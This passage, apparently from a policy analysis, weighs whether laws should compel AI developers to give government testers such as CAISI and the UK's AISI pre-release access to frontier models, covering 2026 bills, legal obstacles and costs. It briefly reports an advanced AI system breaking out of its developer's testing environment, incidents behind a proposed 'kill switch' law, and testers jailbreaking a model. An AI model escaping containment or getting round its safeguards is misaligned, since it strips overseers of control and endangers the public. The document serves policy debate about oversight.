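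The executive order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Latta's group had asked for something similar 20 days earlier, but the White House was already working on an order when the letter arrived. Officials may have drawn on private tests by CAISI or the NSA, though nothing in the order's text shows that they did.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft came out two days after the order, but it was 269 pages long and Roll Call called it "long-expected", so the order can't have prompted it. When they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, co-sponsor Erin Houchin pointed out in a statement that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). None of the six sponsors mentioned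 a government test.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their models, came a day after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to a security incident, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The incident probably affected how the sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, presented the bill more than it affected the bill's contents. By August, Lieu was citing further incidents at Anthropic and Meta as reasons to pass the bill that year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

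These incidents happened during companies' own cybersecurity tests. Testing therefore gave lawmakers evidence, but the evidence came from accidents, which lawmakers learned about because the companies disclosed them. Government access to the models before release played no visible part.

Only Budd's letter (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026) cites results from a government test. It praises CAISI for exposing security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek lets anyone download those models, so CAISI didn't need special access to find the weaknesses.

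There is little public evidence that pre-release tests shaped the bills of 2026, though sponsors pick vivid stories for press releases, and their staff may have read test reports that they never mentioned. Some lawmakers do want more testing. Latta's group asked for a process to monitor sudden jumps in AI capability, building on CAISI's work. Senator Mark Warner has proposed that NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

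One of those bills would have benefited from test findings. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors say that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were so good at hacking that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut them down. Anthropic disputes that the bypass that prompted the order unlocked anything special. A public report from CAISI would have helped Congress decide whom to believe. The sponsors would still have had a fair point about the law, because export controls were not designed for shutting down models.

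### Secret, outdated and selective evidence

Legislators can't easily debate classified findings. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order's tests of hacking ability are secret, while the European Union publishes its criteria for classifying AI systems by risk. A senator who has seen a secret result can't quote it to persuade voters, and independent experts can't check it.

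Unclassified summaries would solve much of this problem. AISI already publishes what kind of attack a model attempted and how often it succeeded, without giving attackers instructions. Latta's group asked for a framework to decide which findings should be public, which should go only to vetted defenders and which should stay inside government. Congress also legislates with secret material, since its annual intelligence bills come with classified annexes that members can read. But a member who relies on an annex can't fully explain her vote to the public.

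Test results may also be out of date before a bill passes. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that many of the advances senators heard about in closed briefings during the previous Congress are already obsolete. A finding that a model can do something dangerous usually stays relevant, because later models tend to be at least as capable, but a finding that no model can do it may hold only until the next release. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's hardest range, and GPT-6 Astra then solved it. An old test result is therefore a better reason to pass a law than to reject one, unless defenders have since dealt with the danger.

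Reports on trends stay useful for longer than results for one model. In late 2025, AISI estimated how fast cyber time horizons were growing. The estimate was soon out of date, but legislators who relied on it would still have known to expect rapid growth and could have written a bill that accounted for it.

A long record of tests could also help Congress decide which models a law should cover. The June draft applied its main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million, a threshold that is easy to check but shows little about how dangerous their models are. Casper and colleagues defend using cost and computing power as rough proxies until governments can evaluate models well. With several years of consistent results, Congress could define covered models by their capabilities and let an agency update the test as the technology changes. Some of those results could come from private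 auditors, who would report to CAISI under the draft, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Agencies also choose which findings to release. Budd wrote his letter in response to the reported ban on CAISI's publications, and asked officials to let CAISI publish as much as possible. If CAISI publishes its results on Chinese models, as it did with Kimi K3, but keeps those on American ones private, Congress will get a lopsided picture. Executive Order 14409 provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers, but doesn't mention Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public couldn't use freedom-of-information requests to get the assessment reports that the government receives, according to PolicyRisk.

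Closed briefings are a partial answer, but it matters who gives them. Anthropic's presentation to the homeland security committee may have been accurate, but the company was describing its own product. According to Lau and colleagues, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that House members launched in November plans to investigate incidents through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. Those contacts can also choose what to reveal.

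Congress could require CAISI to report to named committees twice a year. Each report would list every model CAISI has tested and include the reassuring results as well as the alarming ones. Committee members could then question the testers without the developer in the room. The law would cover tests CAISI already does, so it wouldn't have to compel any company to hand over a model.

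## Whether access must be compelled, and what compulsion costs

Companies agreed to nearly all the pre-release testing that officials have relied on so far. The argument's last two premises are that a law would secure access that these agreements would not, and that the benefit of this extra access outweighs the harm the law does.

### Whether the agreements are enough

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed agreements with CAISI and have good reasons to honor them. Government specialists find faults for free, and if something later goes wrong, a company is in a better position if it has already shown officials its model. Anthropic briefed officials about Mythos Preview before launch, although no law required it.

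Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat behind the American AI Security Act, accepts that "good actors" worked quickly with the government after the Mythos announcement, but wrote that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm" (Gottheimer 2026, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*).

A mandate could matter even if nearly every developer cooperates voluntarily. Suppose developers release 20 models a year and one of them carries almost all the danger. If they refuse access to one model at random, a mandate recovers about 5% of the benefit of testing on average. But the developer of the dangerous model may be more likely to refuse, because it is racing hardest or has the most to lose from a bad report. If the refused model is always the dangerous one, the mandate recovers nearly all the benefit.

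Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, is also missing from the list of five. Nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so officials have more reason to want early access to an open-weight model than to one that stays on its developer's servers.

Voluntary access can also fail even when companies agree to it. A company might give testers three days instead of thirty, or supply a version of the model that still refuses dangerous requests. A law could set a minimum testing period and specify the version, which may matter more than compelling access itself.

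On the other hand, voluntary testing is less voluntary than it used to be. According to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, one of the open questions about the White House framework in July 2026 was whether it was really voluntary. The Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 off the market the month before, and companies that saw this have a strong reason to agree when officials ask to see their next models. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards once most of an industry joins, and that companies that stay out may come under informal pressure.

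If officials can already threaten developers effectively, a mandate adds less access than it seems to. But a developer facing an unwritten threat can't tell how long officials may keep its model or whom it can appeal to, so some developers might prefer a law.

### How AISI missed Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper said comparable American organisations did get access. AISI still had access to American models generally. The Cabinet Office pointed out in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the institute had tested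 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the same week.

A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

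There is good evidence that the White House made this request. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government had worked with Washington to keep AISI's access, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

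It is less certain that the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. The senior official called the request standing policy for "every new frontier model", which would cover Mythos 5.1, but Bloomberg described it as a change of policy. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with either account, because American testers may have finished with that model sooner.

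Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. But a mandate in either country might not have helped. American officials were first in line for the model and had apparently made others wait for it. If the Financial Times is right, American testers already had the model that an American law would have guaranteed them.

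Compelling access to the model under British law would have been hard. AISI has no statutory power to demand a model. The nearest existing powers, such as Ofcom's right under the Online Safety Act to demand information from online services, serve other purposes, and a court seems unlikely to stretch them to cover hacking tests on an unreleased American model.

Parliament could pass a law making testing a condition of selling AI in Britain. Mythos 5.1 wasn't on sale there, but the law might still have given ministers some leverage, because Fable 5.1, which was on general sale, has the same underlying model. They could have threatened to keep Fable 5.1 out of Britain until AISI had tested the underlying model without its extra blocks. Anthropic would then have faced opposite demands from two governments. It would probably have feared a British fine less than the export controls the other government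 had used in June to cut off every foreign user.

Britain secured access through lobbying instead. NDTV Profit reports that Narayan said a summit with King Charles III had helped secure the change, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute had already called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

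An American law that required CAISI to share access or results with named allies could help Britain more than a British law could. The United States might benefit too, because Britain's AISI has greater overall capacity than CAISI, according to Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI.

### What four laws tell officials, and when

Compulsion doesn't have to mean handing over the model. The table compares four legal duties by what officials would learn from them.

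| Law | What officials learn | When they learn it | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Training plans, protection of the weights, results of the company's own tests | Repeatedly, starting before training | None |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of the company's risk assessments; serious incidents | At release; about every three months for internal use; usually within 15 days of finding an incident | None |
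| EU AI Act and its code of practice | That a large model exists; a full risk report; test results if officials demand access | Within two weeks of the model's reaching a size threshold; the report by launch or shortly after | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
| American AI Security Act (not in force) | The NSA's own test results, plus details of training, safety tests and deployment plans | During a review of 30 to 60 days before release | Yes, unless the NSA misses its deadline |

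The 2023 order could have given officials the earliest notice, because it covered models that companies were still planning. It applied to training runs of more than 10²⁶ computing operations in total. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report each quarter on their plans for the following six months, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order. Officials would have had to rely on each company's own account, and a company can only guess what a model it is still planning will be able to do.

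SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model, which gives officials little or no early notice. Developers must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries could alert the state to a dangerous model before its release, but a quarterly schedule would miss one that went from first internal use to release in six weeks, as Mythos Preview did.

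According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to carrying out the law, the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise. Government bodies then check their claims. *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Without that capacity, officials mostly have to take the companies' claims on trust.

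Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, 10²⁵ operations in training. Companies that sign the code of practice also give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a detailed risk report by the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if they send an interim version first. The early notice contains little about capabilities, and the detailed report may come too late for officials to prepare for the launch. Officials can demand access to run their own tests, but the Act mostly concerns models that companies sell in Europe.

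Even where the law grants a power to compel access, it may give that power to the wrong agency. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the right to demand access, so ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to negotiate. The Next Web reports that ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 in September 2026 only after months of talks, and that it still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

Officials would learn the most under the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. It would require developers to give the NSA covered models before their first release and again after substantial modifications, MeriTalk reports. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

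The bill goes well beyond access, because a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, though Gottheimer says in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". To require only access, Congress would have to make the recommendations advisory and let the developer release the model after the 30 days.

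### Which bills require access and nothing more

The other prominent proposals of 2026 also go beyond access. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a draft that would let the government block the release of some models, subject to a challenge in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to verify and test models, but who would run the tests is still in dispute.

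The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a federal department to inspect advanced models and approve them before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train or modify covered systems until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

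Other bills would require less than access. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would make large developers report critical safety incidents and would write CAISI into law, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also require private audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* is about tracking security and safety incidents.

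The closest thing to an access-only mandate is probably an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced systems to take part, handing over code or weights on request. Developers that took part could release their systems whatever the tests found, but those that refused could not deploy them and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

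That bill shows that an access-only mandate still needs either some power over releases or a fine large enough to have the same effect. Otherwise a developer could ignore the request, launch the model and pay the penalty. The bill also requires the department to plan for permanent oversight, so opponents of licensing would have the same reason to distrust it as they had to distrust Carnegie's proposed registry.

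Any of these bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Reports instead of testers

A less burdensome option is to require developers to tell the government what their own tests find. In many publicly documented cases, this would have given officials the main result. Anthropic itself announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" before AISI published anything about the model.

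A company's report can also reach officials sooner than the results of a government test. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 42 days before its announcement. If a law had required the company to test the model and report within three weeks of first internal use, officials would have had the report 21 days before the announcement. Government testers who got access 30 days before the announcement and needed ten days for their work would have reported 20 days before it. The company may well need less than three weeks, because its staff already know the model and have computing power ready.

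The duty would have to cover capabilities as well as incidents, because companies report incidents only after something has gone wrong. According to The Straits Times, the Trump administration's new AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents. That would help officials respond to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but a company whose new model had never misbehaved would have nothing to report, even if the model was very good at hacking.

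Officials who relied only on company reports would lose the comparable results and classified knowledge about weapons that government testers provide. A company may also stop testing once it gets a result that suits its launch plans. AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 through a weakness that OpenAI had evidently not fixed after its own tests.

Companies may also lie in their reports, and the penalties for lying can be weak. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If officials checked one report in ten closely enough to catch a lie, the expected fine for lying would be at most $100,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the expected fine at the same rate of checking would be up to €60 million. The risk of whistleblowers and damage to a company's reputation also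 deter lying in both places.

Tax authorities face a similar problem and solve it by making everyone file a return and auditing a few. A law could likewise make every large developer report, and let government testers demand access to the model when a report shows a capability jump, looks implausible or comes up in a random draw. This would give officials most of the information about ordinary models and reserve the testers for the hard cases.

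Anthropic favours a similar approach and has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would require developers to test their models and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Private evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Agencies other than Commerce could not suspend a model at all.

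That last clause would suit a company that lost a product to an export order in June. Private evaluators may also hesitate to offend the industry that gives them work. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer also argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

### Theft and leaks

An unreleased model may be its developer's most valuable secret, and each additional person with access makes it more likely to leak or be stolen. In the earlier invented example, a mandate was worth $10 million per model before costs. If stolen weights would cause $10 billion of harm, an extra 0.1% chance of theft cancels that benefit.

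The security risk of compelled testing depends mostly on where the model runs. Testers can usually connect to the developer's own servers, so the weights never leave the company. This prevents the worst outcome, which is someone stealing the weights from the government. Testers can still leak what they learn, such as a new way round the safeguards, and a foreign spy might find a small government office easier to get into than a frontier laboratory. An access-only law could forbid officials to copy weights except for classified tests that can only run on government computers.

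Business secrets are harder to protect, because a model's release date and test scores are valuable to rivals and investors. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year. Executive Order 14409 also calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections. But Ropes & Gray noted in June that the details were still open to negotiation, and advised developers to read the terms before opting in. Developers couldn't opt out of a mandate, so Congress would have to write adequate terms into the law.

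### Searches, property and speech

A developer could challenge a mandate in court as an unreasonable search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. Inspectors face fewer restrictions in "closely regulated" industries, but the Court counted only four of these: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. It is unlikely to add AI development to the list.

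Congress could satisfy *Patel* by letting developers take their objections to a judge before they hand anything over. But if the judge took three weeks, most of a 30-day window would be gone. The law would then have to delay the release until the ruling, or start the process much earlier, for instance when the developer's staff begin using the model.

Trade secrets also count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data that pesticide makers gave a federal agency, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's secrets and then discloses them or uses them for other purposes. The ruling wouldn't stop Congress from requiring access, but a careless agency could cost taxpayers a great deal.

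The free-speech objection is probably stronger against the alternatives than against compelled testing, because letting an official run a test doesn't require the company to say anything. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because the state was forcing them to speak on controversial subjects. A developer could challenge a duty to publish its opinion of its model's risks on similar grounds, though a duty to report test scores confidentially looks much less vulnerable.

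Laws that require official permission before publishing face the strictest scrutiny. An appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code can be protected speech. It is unsettled whether model weights can be too, but if they can, a licence requirement or a power to delay release would be more vulnerable in court than a mandate that only requires access. A compulsory 30-day wait could still be challenged.

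### Too few testers, and delay

A mandate entitles officials to test models but doesn't supply the testers. If a law covered 30 releases a year, counting major updates, and each one took four testers 20 working days, the testing would take 2,400 person-days a year, or about 11 full-time testers. Even CAISI's $10 million budget could pay for that many.

The averages understate the difficulty because launches can coincide. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models on a single day in September 2026, and testing all three at once would have needed 12 people, leaving none to build harder tests for the next generation. A hacking specialist also can't fill in for a virologist, and both could earn far more at the companies they are testing. FedScoop reports that the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. Congress would still have to provide the money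 in a separate spending bill.

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could go ahead when the NSA ran out of time, so a shortage of testers would weaken the review more than it would delay the product. If time spent waiting for a developer's answers counted towards the NSA's limit, the developer could gain by replying slowly. Under a licence, the same shortage would delay every release.

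Delaying a release for testing also costs the developer money. If a new model earned $10 million a day, a 30-day delay would postpone $300 million of sales. The developer would collect much of that later, but might lose some to a rival outside the law's reach. The delay is shorter if testing overlaps with work the company would do anyway. If testers had had access to Mythos Preview from its first day of internal use, a 30-day review would not have delayed the announcement, and a 60-day review would have delayed it by 18 days.

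The delay to defenders may be more serious. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox depended on early access to Mythos Preview. If a law had made Anthropic wait 30 days before sharing the model with anyone outside government, Mozilla would have started up to a month later. Officials would have had warning of a danger, but the best-documented remedy for it would have been postponed. A sensible mandate would let the developer give trusted defenders the model at the same time as the government.

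### Whether developers would be less open

Testers need help that is hard to write into a law. Companies explain how to get the best from a model, mention odd behaviour their own staff have noticed, and sometimes share unfinished safeguards. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that mark industry-wide capability jumps, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A company that is forced to cooperate may give testers only what the statute lists.

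De Zoete runs a voluntary institute, so he would be expected to praise voluntary access. Compulsion and candour coexist in other industries. American airlines operate under detailed safety law, yet pilots also confidentially report their own mistakes to a scheme run by NASA, partly because the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for honest errors that they report promptly. A testing law could similarly protect developers from punishment for weaknesses they disclose.

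The 2026 record suggests that companies fear what officials might do with test findings more than they fear having to provide access. Anthropic voluntarily gave the government access to Fable 5, but officials still used export law in a way that left the company unable to offer the product for over two weeks. A mandate that covered only access wouldn't stop officials from doing this again, so developers might share as little as possible whether testing was voluntary or required. Congress could reassure developers by limiting the use of test findings in enforcement, but officials would then be less able to act on the most alarming ones.

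### Models that the law can't reach

A mandate on American developers would leave out Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, whose models anyone can download. Congress could extend it to every company that sells AI in the United States. But a foreign developer might refuse to submit an unreleased model to an American spy agency, and Ropes & Gray notes that submitting one could raise national security concerns in the developer's home country. If the developer refused and published the weights abroad, Americans could still download them. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices but would not stop a criminal from running one at home.

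An American mandate would not cover Chinese developers, but this gap matters less for early warning than it would for a ban. The leading American closed models have been several months ahead, so a dangerous ability will probably appear in one of them first, where a mandate would let officials see it. They could then check each Chinese model on the day its weights come out. If a Chinese developer took the lead, an American mandate would give officials no early warning of its new abilities.

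A mandate could reach American open-weight developers, and it might be most useful there. It would have to be written carefully, because the 30-day wait and the paperwork would most burden universities and small companies that publish models for free. Congress could exempt them by size or spending, as Anthropic's framework does. According to Baker Botts, that framework covers only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Such an exemption would also excuse a small team with an unusually capable model.
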